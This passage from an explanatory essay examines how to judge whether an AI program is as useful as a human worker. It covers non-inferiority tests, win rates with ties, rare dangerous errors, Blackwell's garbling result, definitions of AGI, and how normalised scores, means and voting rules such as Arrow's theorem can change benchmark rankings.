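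Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, a model does best on their test by always giving the majority's answer. A program that made the same mistakes as most people would therefore get a perfect result.

When one answer is very common, a rater can also agree with others often without judging each case. On a ward where most sheets are fine, a nurse who approved every sheet without reading it would usually agree with careful colleagues. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, people gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Of the six models, only the small Mistral model gave that mark about as often, and only it passed on consistency. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues propose giving rarer labels more weight.

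Omar and colleagues found that when people's agreement was below 0.1, even a program that answered at random could pass their test, because there was little agreement for it to reduce. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also simulated a panel in which a large group and a small group held different views. A model that matched the large group usually passed, while one that matched the small group rarely did.

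One set of photographs came with correct labels, so the researchers could check the test's results against the truth. A typical person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right. It is much weaker evidence for tasks on which most people make the same mistake. For those, evaluators need a source of truth outside the panel, such as what later happened to the patients.

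If the hospital has one pharmacist whose judgment it trusts, it can use a variant of the test by Calderon and colleagues that compares the model and less expert people with that pharmacist. The result then depends on how often the pharmacist is right rather than on a vote.

### A test on reverse engineering

Reverse engineers work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two programs that 48 people had already analysed for an earlier study. One program used a custom communication protocol, and the other managed encrypted files. Analysts could earn up to seven points on each program, one for each important thing they understood.

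Doria and colleagues compared the models with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program, a demanding baseline. Each model made five attempts. The researchers set the margin at one point because even strong human analysts sometimes missed an item, and they corrected for running 18 tests.

| | Protocol | Encrypted files |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
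| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were non-inferior to the top ten on both programs. They averaged about 11 minutes for each program, while the people took 75 minutes for one and 47 for the other.

Doria and colleagues had also planned to compare people with a "frontier" group of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This group averaged 5.2 on the protocol and failed, because its shortfall could have been as large as 2.2 points. The average is a poor guide for someone choosing a single model, because two of the three matched the best people and Gemini's low scores pulled the average down.

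The result is strong for these two programs. Its main limitation is that five attempts at one program don't test a model on any others, so the study can't establish how the models would do on reverse engineering in general. The seven-point scale also left little room above the top people's 6.7, so a model that understood far more than they did could have scored only slightly higher.

The margin also counts every point equally. If a model misses only the security hole that an attacker would use, a client may not think its report is as good as a human expert's. Another model, GPT-5.1, assigned the scores. It agreed with a panel of human graders on 94.5% of a sample of 200 items. That seems accurate enough for gaps as wide as Gemini's, but grading errors matter more when a margin of one point decides the result.

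### Wins, ties and losses

Evaluators often have judges compare two pieces of work side by side and then report a win rate, as in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Suppose judges compare the program's sheets with Ana's and prefer the program's 20% of the time, Ana's 50% of the time, and neither the remaining 30%. The program then wins or ties in 50% of comparisons, and Ana wins or ties in 80%. The vendor can make the program sound equal to Ana by reporting only the first figure.

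| Way of counting | Program | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 20% | 50% |
| Wins or ties | 50% | 80% |
| Each tie counts as half a win | 35% | 65% |
| Ties left out | 29% | 71% |

If the two were equally good and still tied 30% of the time, each would win 35% of the comparisons, so the program would need 65% "wins or ties" to match Ana. The percentage needed to match her depends on how often they tie, so a reader can't work it out unless the evaluators report wins, ties and losses separately.

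Quoting only part of a result from the alternative annotator test can mislead in the same way. When the task was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched or beat a randomly chosen expert 77% of the time. But it failed against all three experts, whose own figures also included ties.

To test for non-inferiority with such comparisons, the hospital can subtract the program's losses from its wins, which gives −30 points here, and check whether the interval around that difference stays within a margin. It should also look at why the judges declared ties, because thirty ties in a hundred may mean that the sheets were equally good or that the judges were in a hurry.

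### Equal averages, unequal risks

A win rate also leaves out how much better or worse the work was. Suppose reviewers score 1,000 sheets from each worker on a scale of 0 to 100. Ana gets 95 on every sheet. The program gets 96 on 990 sheets and 0 on the other ten, which each give a dangerous dose. It wins 99% of the comparisons and has a slightly higher average than Ana, 95.04. But if each dangerous sheet puts a patient back in hospital at a cost of $20,000, the program's mistakes cost an average of $200 per sheet, which is probably more than Ana charges.

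The pattern of mistakes can matter as well as their number. A tired translator's mistakes tend to be scattered across different patients and drugs. A program that misreads one drug's name may do so on every sheet, so all ten failures affect patients who take that drug, perhaps within a single week.

Krishnamachari similarly recommends reporting the worst few per cent of a computer system's response times alongside the typical one, because an average can hide the rare long delays that users notice most. For drugs, the European Medicines Agency treats non-inferior safety as a separate objective, and notes that meeting a margin doesn't automatically lead to a favourable decision about benefits and risks. The hospital could likewise allow a 5-point margin for sheets that need any correction and a far smaller one for dangerous errors.

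The hospital would struggle to test that smaller margin directly. A trial of 200 sheets has a 13% chance of containing no dangerous errors if the program makes them on 1% of sheets, and an 82% chance if it makes them on one sheet in a thousand. The hospital would need about 3,000 sheets without a dangerous error before it could be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in a thousand. To compare the program with Ana, it would need even more. If both made dangerous errors on 0.5% of sheets and the hospital would accept a rate at most 0.1 percentage points higher from the program, it would need about 78,000 sheets from each of them to give the program an 80% chance of passing.

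More practically, the hospital can collect sheets on which a mistake would do the most harm, such as those for blood thinners, insulin and children's doses, and have a pharmacist check every number. The program will probably fail more often on these than in ordinary use, so the hospital can't treat the result as the overall failure rate. But it can give Ana the same sheets, compare her dangerous errors with the program's, and decide which kinds of sheet the program should never translate alone.

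## What would it take to be as useful for every task?

Even if a program matches Ana at translating discharge sheets, the hospital may not know whether it is as useful as she is. Christiano's informal answer is that a program has to be as useful as Hugh "for the tasks we care most about", but this doesn't specify what happens on the other tasks.

One reader of the 2018 abridgement objected to this. Suppose someone cares a lot about music and a little about comedy, and an AI system slightly improves the music he listens to but leaves him unable to get any comedy. The reader doubted that anyone should call such a system useful.

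The strength of this objection depends on how the comedy disappears. If the system tells bad jokes, the listener can use it for music and go to a comedy club for jokes. If it puts the comedians out of business, that loss is a side effect of using it for music, and the substitution definition already limits side effects. The objection is strongest when one worker has to do everything. A hospital that can afford only Ana or the program can't use the program for translations and have someone else handle the telephone calls.

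The obvious repair is to drop the words "care most about" and require the program to be as useful as Hugh for every task.

### Dominance

One worker dominates another on a list of tasks if the first is at least as good at every task. Suppose the hospital gives Ana 80 points for translating sheets, 70 for calming worried families and 60 for training colleagues. A program that scores 85, 75 and 60 dominates her. The hospital doesn't have to decide how much calming families matters compared with translating sheets, because Ana wouldn't come out ahead under any weighting.

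If a program scores 95, 40 and 70, neither it nor Ana dominates the other, so dominance doesn't rank them. An average would, but only by letting a strength in one task make up for a weakness in another.

When a list of tasks is long, most pairs of workers can't be ranked, because each worker is better at some of the tasks. If a coin toss decided which of two workers was better at each task, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time on a list of three tasks, but only once in 512 times on a list of ten. Pairs of people can be ranked more often than this, since someone who is good at one kind of mental work is usually good at others. Machines' abilities are less consistent. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, describe AI as "jagged", because it does some things that people find very difficult and often does badly at tasks that look easy. They suspect that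 the data used to train AI records what people do but contains little information about some of the brain functions behind it. If so, we can expect dominance to stay rare until developers find other data.

Adding a task to the list can end a program's dominance but can never create it. A vendor therefore has a reason to keep the list short, while a critic can always look for another task to add. Readers learn little about the program from either of them without knowing which tasks are on the list.

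### Situations that might arise

Christiano used a version of dominance in his 2016 essay on capability amplification, the procedure in which a person answers hard questions by consulting many copies of a weaker system. To define when the resulting system was better than the original, he compared their policies, the rules that determine what a system does in response to what it observes. Policy A ranks at least as high as policy B if "we are at least as happy with" A as with B in any situation we think might arise in practice.

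This avoids dividing work into tasks, but it assumes that people can foresee the situations. A hospital that has only considered typed instructions may have no opinion on what its program should do with a doctor's handwriting. It also assumes that "we" agree. A nurse may be happier with a program that stops to ask about every abbreviation, while the manager who pays for the delays may prefer one that guesses. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that people are always happier with the better work.

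Christiano's ordering leaves pairs unranked too, so one policy can be "no better than another" without being equal or worse, because neither ranks above the other. Christiano's essay describes a chain from a weak policy to a strong one, in which each policy is "no better than" an amplified version of the one before. A reader pointed out that this condition is too weak. If amplifying a Spanish translation program produces a better Spanish translation program, the next policy in the chain could be one that translates only Korean, since it isn't better than the improved Spanish program in every situation. The chain works as intended only if each amplified policy is at least as good as the next policy.

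The situations have to be limited in some way, because no program could match a person at everything. In an appendix, Christiano imagines that his brain contains a random function. Anyone can give him a string of zeros and ones and he will reply with a zero or a one, but the only way to learn his reply is to ask him. A program that can't ask him therefore can't match him at this task. Similarly, Ana can tell the hospital what she dreamed last night, and a program couldn't do that without asking her.

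A more general obstacle is that no single learning method works best for every problem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) invokes this result, known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose four closed boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, and someone opens three and guesses the colour in the fourth. There are 16 possible arrangements, and any rule for guessing is right in exactly 8 of them. If a person always guesses the more common colour among the three and a machine always guesses the less common one, each is right exactly where the other is wrong, so neither does as well as the other in every arrangement.

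In life, whoever filled the boxes usually had a reason, so a person who expects a pattern will win more often. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that is better on every conceivable problem, but not one that is better on every problem people actually have. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general AI by whether they cover everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They reject the first range as unachievable and dislike the last two because a machine might be most useful for important work that no human can do. That is a fair objection to making human abilities the goal of AI research, but someone who wants to know whether a program can replace Hugh needs to consider only the tasks Hugh can do.

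### An exact result for information

If two workers do nothing except supply information, the first is at least as useful as the second for every decision exactly when adding noise to the first worker's reports could produce the second's. This holds whatever the decision-maker believed beforehand and however serious each mistake would be. Economists call the noisy version a garbling. The mathematician David Blackwell proved the result in 1951 and extended it in 1953, and *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates it.

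If adding noise to source A can turn it into source B, then A is at least as useful for every decision, because anyone who has A can add the noise and do whatever a user of B would have done. More surprisingly, if no noise will turn A into B, then B is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this second claim using geometry. Each source makes a set of strategies possible, and if B allows a strategy that A doesn't, a flat surface can separate that strategy from everything A allows. The numbers that describe the surface can then serve as the payoffs of a decision for which B is better.

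Suppose half the parts a factory makes are faulty. A human inspector correctly judges 80% of the faulty parts and 80% of the sound ones. A machine catches every faulty part but clears only 60% of the sound ones. Both judge 80% of all parts correctly, so they would tie on a test of accuracy.

Now suppose that a false alarm, which scraps a sound part, costs 3, and a miss, which ships a faulty one, costs 1. Out of 100 parts, the human misses 10 and scraps 10 sound ones, at a cost of 10 + 30 = 40, or 0.4 per part. The machine misses none but scraps 20 sound parts, at a cost of 60. The factory would do better to ignore the machine and ship everything, which costs 50, or 0.5 per part. Reversing the two costs leaves the human's figure unchanged but reduces the machine's to 0.2:

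| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Lowest expected loss per part with the human | Lowest expected loss per part with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

*Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that when two sources change places like this, neither can be a garbling of the other. In this example, the machine flags every faulty part, so the factory could match the human's 80% catch rate by ignoring 20% of the machine's alarms at random. But the machine also flags 40% of sound parts, so the factory would still scrap 32% of them, while the human scraps only 20%. The factory couldn't use the human's verdicts to imitate the machine either. The human flags some faulty parts and clears others, so the factory would have to scrap every part to be sure of never clearing a faulty one, as the machine does.

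By the same arithmetic, the machine would have to clear 75% of sound parts to be as useful as the inspector for every task. The factory could then ignore one alarm in five and get exactly the inspector's results, with 80% of faulty parts caught and 20% of sound parts scrapped. This would make the machine at least as valuable as the inspector, whatever the mistakes cost and however common faults were. The calculation is this simple because a part is either faulty or sound. For such cases, according to *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021), Blackwell's 1953 paper gives a condition that people can check on a graph.

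The choice of inspector depends as much on how common faults are as on what mistakes cost. In a factory where 1% of parts are faulty, the original machine, which clears 60%, is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs less than about 25 times as much, the factory should ignore both inspectors and ship everything.

The factory might also do better to keep both inspectors. Suppose half the parts are faulty again, each false alarm adds 3 to the loss, and the two inspectors' mistakes are unrelated. The machine can clear the parts it classifies as sound and pass the other 70 in every 100 to the human. The factory then misses 10 faulty parts and scraps only 4 sound ones, which lowers the loss from 0.4 to 0.22 per part.

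Because Blackwell's ordering leaves so many pairs of sources unranked, *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls it "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one. Another way to rank more pairs is to consider fewer decisions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only decisions where higher actions are worth more in higher states, as when sicker patients need more of a drug. The factory can also narrow the range of decisions. If half its parts are faulty and it knows that a miss always costs more than a false alarm, the machine is better for every decision the factory will face.

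Christiano's definition of usefulness has the same form as Blackwell's result, with projects in place of decisions and conversions in place of noise. But Blackwell's sources only report on a fixed question, and the person using them knows their error rates and makes the best possible use of their reports. Ana also acts on what she knows and notices problems nobody asked her about. The garbling test can compare the inspectors, but no one has found an equivalent calculation for her.

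### How definitions of general AI limit "every"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with the range of mental abilities that humans have. People who define it must also decide which tasks to include and how many a machine may fail and still qualify.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels of AGI based on how a system compares with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, it compares the system only with people fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of these adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean the Competent level and reserves "superintelligence" for something far stronger. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues,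 2026) proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing them with a broad sample of adults. The most exact wording is in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of forecasters, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Standard | Range of work | Share the system must master | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
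| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Cognitive tasks | Most | Median adult with the skill |
| A profile above the human median (Burnell and colleagues) | Ten mental faculties | All ten | Median adult with at least upper secondary education |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 |
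| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | All areas of human activity | Virtually all | Large groups of experts |

Words such as "most" and "virtually all" are imprecise. Morris and colleagues think that the required share of a test should be very high but "probably not be 100%", since individual people also fail at some things, but they don't give a figure. They also consider it impossible to list every task that a general system could do, so they want testers to keep adding new ones. A forecast by the AI Futures Project defined AGI by performance at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader complained that nobody had specified what "virtually" meant.

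A 90% threshold is clearer, but the result still depends on how people count tasks. Suppose a translator's job consists of ten tasks, and a program can do all except clearing up ambiguous abbreviations. It can do 90% of the tasks, so it qualifies. If someone splits the remaining task into spotting the ambiguity, calling the hospital ward and recording the answer, the program can do only nine of twelve tasks, or 75%, and fails.

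In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they criticize Morris and colleagues for treating systems as either "narrow" or "general". Having five levels makes it easier to describe a program that can do most office work but not all of it.

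Definitions also can't always be ranked by how strict they are. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus for being too strict in one way and too lax in another. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, but not carrying out long projects or having new scientific insights. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, while a system that could do every desk job could fail it for lack of robotic skills.

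### A standard no person meets

AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, would have to outperform excellent practitioners of every desk profession, including accounting and law. No human can do this. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. That standard is far lower if read literally, because a well-educated adult is seldom expert in more than one or two professions. So "human-level" can mean the level of one person or of a whole workforce.

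Even the median can be a hard standard when a system has to exceed it on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but a system just above every median would match or beat someone on every faculty only if that person were below the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, that would be one person in 1,024. People's abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger. If scores were bell-shaped and every two faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about one person in eleven. The same share of people would be above the median on all ten faculties and so meet the standard themselves.

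A machine with uneven abilities will be much better than humans at many tasks by the time it matches them at its weakest ones. Genewein and colleagues expect this of the first AGI, because current systems are already superhuman in many respects. If we wait for a machine to match people at every task before calling it as useful as a person, it may by then be much more useful.

The standard of being as useful for every task also gets much harder to meet as the list of tasks grows. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of matching professionals in each of 44 occupations, and each result is independent of the others. Its chance of matching them in all 44 is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. If it needs to match them in at least 40, the chance is about 55%. Results in different occupations are rarely independent, because a program that forgets what a client said yesterday will have trouble in most of them. If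 the program always either succeeded in all 44 or failed in all 44, its chance of matching professionals in every one would be 90%.

These differences matter when people compare forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement by 2050 if it did happen before 2100. If the definition had required most occupations instead of every one, a consistent forecaster would have given the same or a higher chance of AGI existing by any particular year, because any system that meets the strict definition also meets the looser one.

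Proving parity in every occupation is harder still. Suppose the program equals professionals in all 44, and evaluators run a separate non-inferiority test for each. If each test gives an equally good program an 80% chance of passing, as in the hospital's trial of 1,000 sheets from each worker, the program's chance of passing all 44 independent tests is about one in 18,000. The evaluators don't need the usual correction for running many tests, because the program must pass every one, so each extra test is another chance to fail. To give the program even a 50% chance of passing them all, they would have to raise its chance on each test to 98.4%, which would take a little more than twice as much work from every participant.

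## What happens when scores on different tasks are combined?

Few programs match people at every task, so evaluators often combine a program's results into one number or ranking. If a program beats Ana at some tasks and loses to her at others, the method used to combine the results can determine whether it comes out ahead of her overall, even if everyone agrees on how it did at each task.

### Human-normalised scores

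Results on different tasks come in different units, such as points, percentages or minutes. To put them on a common scale, researchers often calculate a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (machine − baseline) ÷ (human − baseline).

The baseline is usually what a player or worker with no skill would achieve. A machine that does no better than the baseline gets 0, and one that equals the reference human gets 1, or 100%.

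These scores became common in research on video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced software for testing programs on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. One of the paper's methods was to divide each score by what random play would earn. In the game Freeway, random play earns almost nothing, so scores of 10 to 20 points became normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning program got a normalised score above 1.

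The scale is easier to interpret when it includes a human's score. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, published scores for random play and for professional game testers, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so a machine with 16.1 points is halfway between them and gets 50%. If researchers added up the raw points instead, Boxing would barely affect the total, because the human earns only 12 points in Boxing but 69,571 in Private Eye.

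Even with normalised scores, a program can raise its average much further by excelling at Breakout than at Pong. A Pong match ends when one side reaches 21 points, so even a perfect player can't get more than 118%. In Breakout, 400 points would be worth 1,383%.

A score above 1 shows only that the machine beat whoever set the human score, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes such scores as suggesting "superhuman ability". The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose Ana gets 90 of 100 discharge sheets right and a program gets 75. If the baseline is a blank page, which gets none right, the program scores 83%. If the baseline is an old free program that gets 60 right, the new one scores only 50%. With that same baseline, if a tired translator who got 62 right had set the human score instead of Ana, the new program would score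 750%, because the human would be only 2 sheets above the baseline.

### Ten times as good at one task

Suppose a program does work as good as Ana's, but translates sheets ten times as fast as she does and takes twice as long to calm a family or train a colleague. With a baseline of zero, its scores are 10, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Summary | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.67 | How much more does it produce if both spend an hour on each task and an hour of Ana's work is worth the same on all three? |
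| Geometric mean | 1.36 | By what factor do they typically differ, if being twice as fast at one task cancels being half as fast at another? |
| Harmonic mean | 0.73 | How fast does it finish a fixed amount of work that would take Ana equally long on each task? |
| Capped mean | 0.67 | How close does it come to her level on average, if exceeding it earns nothing extra? |
| Median | 0.5 | How does it do on the middle task? |
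| Share at parity | 1 in 3 | On how many tasks does it at least match her? |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, which is ∛2.5, or about 1.36. The capped mean is the average after any score above 1 is reduced to 1.

The program is worth nearly four Anas, as the arithmetic mean implies, only if the hospital can use ten times as many translations. If the hospital instead has enough of each task to take Ana ten hours, she needs 30 hours in total, while the program needs 1 + 20 + 20 = 41. The program's overall speed is then 30 ÷ 41, or 0.73 of hers, which is the harmonic mean.

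Computer engineers met the same problem when they compared machines' speeds. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, gives an example in which one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another runs each in 20 seconds. If each computer is rated by the arithmetic mean of its speeds on the two programs, the first is about ten times as fast as the second, although it takes 25 times as long to finish both.

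Similar disagreements turned up in the Atari results. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, compared their program, Agent57, with others on 57 games, including DeepMind's earlier MuZero:

| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human score | 51 | 57 |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 117% |

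MuZero has a higher mean and median than Agent57, but it learned almost nothing in some games. Its capped mean implies that it averaged only about 4% on the six games where it didn't beat the human score. The 5th percentile makes this failure obvious because it measures how a program does near the bottom of its range. Agent57 was the first program of its kind to beat the human score on every game, so it dominates the human testers on this list of tasks.

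Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) give a hypothetical example of two programs tested on twenty tasks in a post for general readers, also titled *Agent57*. Program A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight. Program B scores 150% on all twenty. A has the higher mean (240%) and the higher median (200%), but is useless at eight tasks, while B exceeds the human level at all twenty.

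*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. A few huge scores affect it less than they affect the mean, and it can detect an improvement with fewer test runs than the median. But A would still beat B, 230% to 150%, because the interquartile mean discards five of A's eight failures. The paper also recommends the optimality gap, the average amount by which a program falls short of a target such as the human level. That gap is 40 points for A and zero for B.

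Developers can also tune a program to improve a particular summary statistic. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), they can easily get a high median but a poor mean by tuning the program for the games near the middle of its results.

The capped mean and the lowest scores are the most useful of these summaries for deciding whether a program can replace a person. Like the substitution definition, the capped mean gives a program no credit for exceeding what the person could do. But it can hide a failure, because a program with a capped mean of 90% may be slightly worse than the human at every task or hopeless at one task in ten. The lowest scores distinguish these cases. If the failed task were essential, a hospital could work around the slight shortfall much more easily than the failure.

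### When both sides can claim to be better

Suppose a program scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and Ana scores 20 on each. The vendor divides the program's scores by Ana's, gets 0.5 and 2, and averages them to claim that its program is 1.25 times as good as she is on average. Ana can divide her scores by the program's, get 2 and 0.5, and use the same average to claim that she is 1.25 times as good as the program.

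Human-normalised averages tend to favour machines. They divide the machine's score on each task by the human's, and this ratio can't fall below 0 when the machine does worse but has no upper limit when it does better. Dividing by the machine's scores instead would tend to favour the human for the same reason.

In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued for summarising normalised results with the geometric mean. Here it is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever worker is the reference, so the program and Ana tie. As the textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* explains, the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the human's scores cancel out when two machines are compared. An unusually weak human baseline on one task can make both machines look better, but it can't change which ranks higher.

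This remedy has costs. The geometric mean of running times isn't proportional to the total time, and Smith used Fleming and Wallace's own data to show why that matters. Their three processors ran two programs, with a weight of 0.6 on one and 0.4 on the other:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
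| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Y takes the longest to do the work, but it ranks as the fastest because its geometric mean time is the lowest. Smith concluded that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong".

The geometric mean also handles failures badly. If a program is twice as good as people at nineteen tasks and scores 0 on the twentieth, its geometric mean is 0, the same as if it had failed at everything. If a machine does worse than the baseline on a task, its human-normalised score is negative, and the geometric mean may not exist. And because only proportional changes count, an improvement from 1% to 2% of the human level raises the result as much as one from 50% to 100%, even though a machine at 2% is still of little practical use.

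Smith instead added up the results before dividing. The program has 50 points in total and Ana has 40, so the program is 1.25 times as good as Ana, and Ana is 0.8 times as good as the program. These two ratios agree, but the method works only if the results share a unit, such as hours or dollars. If some points are for translations and others are for telephone calls, somebody must first decide how many translation points a telephone point is worth.

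### Tasks as voters

People can avoid that decision by looking only at who did better on each task, not by how much. Each task then counts as a ballot that ranks the workers. If Ana does better than a program on most tasks, she wins the vote.

With three workers, the vote can go round in a circle. Suppose the hospital ranks Ana and two programs, P and Q, on three tasks:

| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
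|---|---|---|---|
| Translating sheets | Ana | P | Q |
| Calming families | P | Q | Ana |
| Training colleagues | Q | Ana | P |

Ana beats P at translating and training. P beats Q at translating and calming families. Q beats Ana at calming families and training. So Ana beats P, P beats Q, and Q beats Ana, each by two tasks to one.

A manager who compares Ana, P and Q in pairs can make any of them the final choice by deciding which pair to compare first. If he starts with Ana and P, Ana wins but then loses to Q. If he starts with P and Q, P wins but then loses to Ana. If he starts with Q and Ana, Q wins but then loses to P.

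The same pattern occurs in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined results on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, treating measures of performance rather than tasks as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers and Qwen1.5 the longest. On a majority of these measures, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

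### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Applied to tasks and workers, his theorem concerns five conditions:

- The method works for every possible set of rankings.
- It always produces a complete overall ranking with no cycles.
- If one worker does better than another on every task, that worker ranks higher overall.
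- The overall order of two workers depends only on how each task ranks those two, and not on anyone else.
- No single task decides the order of every pair of workers regardless of the other tasks.

With at least three workers and at least two tasks, no method that uses only rankings can meet all five.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when the hospital compares Ana with just one program. Majority rule then meets every condition, because a cycle needs three workers and there is no third worker to affect how the two are ranked. It can still give a poor result, because counting wins ignores how large and how important the differences are.

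Once the hospital adds a second program or a second translator, it has to give up at least one condition. Majority rule doesn't guarantee a ranking without cycles. Many benchmarks instead rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins across all tasks. This always produces a ranking, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

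An example by Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, shows how. It has nine tasks, and its models can stand for Ana and the programs. Suppose the hospital has ranked Ana, P and Q, and then considers another program, R:

| Number of tasks | Ranking without R | Ranking with R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ana, P, Q | Ana, P, R, Q |
| 3 | P, Q, Ana | P, R, Q, Ana |
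| 2 | Q, Ana, P | Q, Ana, P, R |

Without R, Ana and P each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and tie for first. With R, P wins 19 of 27 and Ana only 16, so P takes the lead. Ana's and P's scores haven't changed, and Ana still does better than P on six of the nine tasks. R is worse than P at every task, so nobody with access to P would choose it. A vendor could therefore move its program above the human by getting the evaluators to include a bad competitor.

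The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more than rankings. If each worker's average depends only on that worker's own scores, adding R can't change the order of Ana and P. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that when tasks have very different scales, one of them can largely determine the average, and that averages reward progress on tasks where points are easier to gain.

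### Different rules on the same results

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed eight voting rules for benchmarks and applied several to existing results. The plurality rule counts only first places. On each task, the Borda rule gives a system one point for every system it beats, while the Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. The Copeland rule counts the rivals a system beats on a majority of tasks and subtracts the number that beat it in the same way.

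On GLUE, a set of English-language tasks with 30 entries, the human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher under some rules than by average score. It came second under the plurality and Dowdall rules, because people had the best results on several tasks. Under the Copeland rule, it tied with two language models. So a headline that machines had overtaken people on GLUE could exaggerate the machines' lead simply because the benchmark used an average.

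The winner sometimes depended less on how the scores were combined. On GLUE, five voting rules all gave the same winner as averaging, but on the harder SuperGLUE, three of the five gave a different one.

Rofin and colleagues also added systems to the GLUE list one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the order of two already there. This happened about nine times per trial with the Dowdall rule, eight with Borda, three with Copeland and never with the average. It happened about five times with plurality, which also left 25 systems tied because most systems never come first on any task. Plurality is therefore a poor rule for ranking the full list, though a reasonable one for picking a specialist.

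### Broad tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt studied how easily irrelevant changes could change the model rankings on existing benchmarks, and whether this depended on how diverse the tasks were. They measured diversity by how much the order of the models differed between tasks. This measure is 0 if the order is the same on every task and 1 if the rankings look random.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt made the irrelevant change by replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. Suppose one model gets 90% on a yes-or-no test and another gets 70%. If half the answer key is random, each model will be right about half the time on that part, so their expected scores become 70% and 60%. The better model's lead has halved, so the test counts for half as much in the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of these changes that would disturb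 the overall ranking most.

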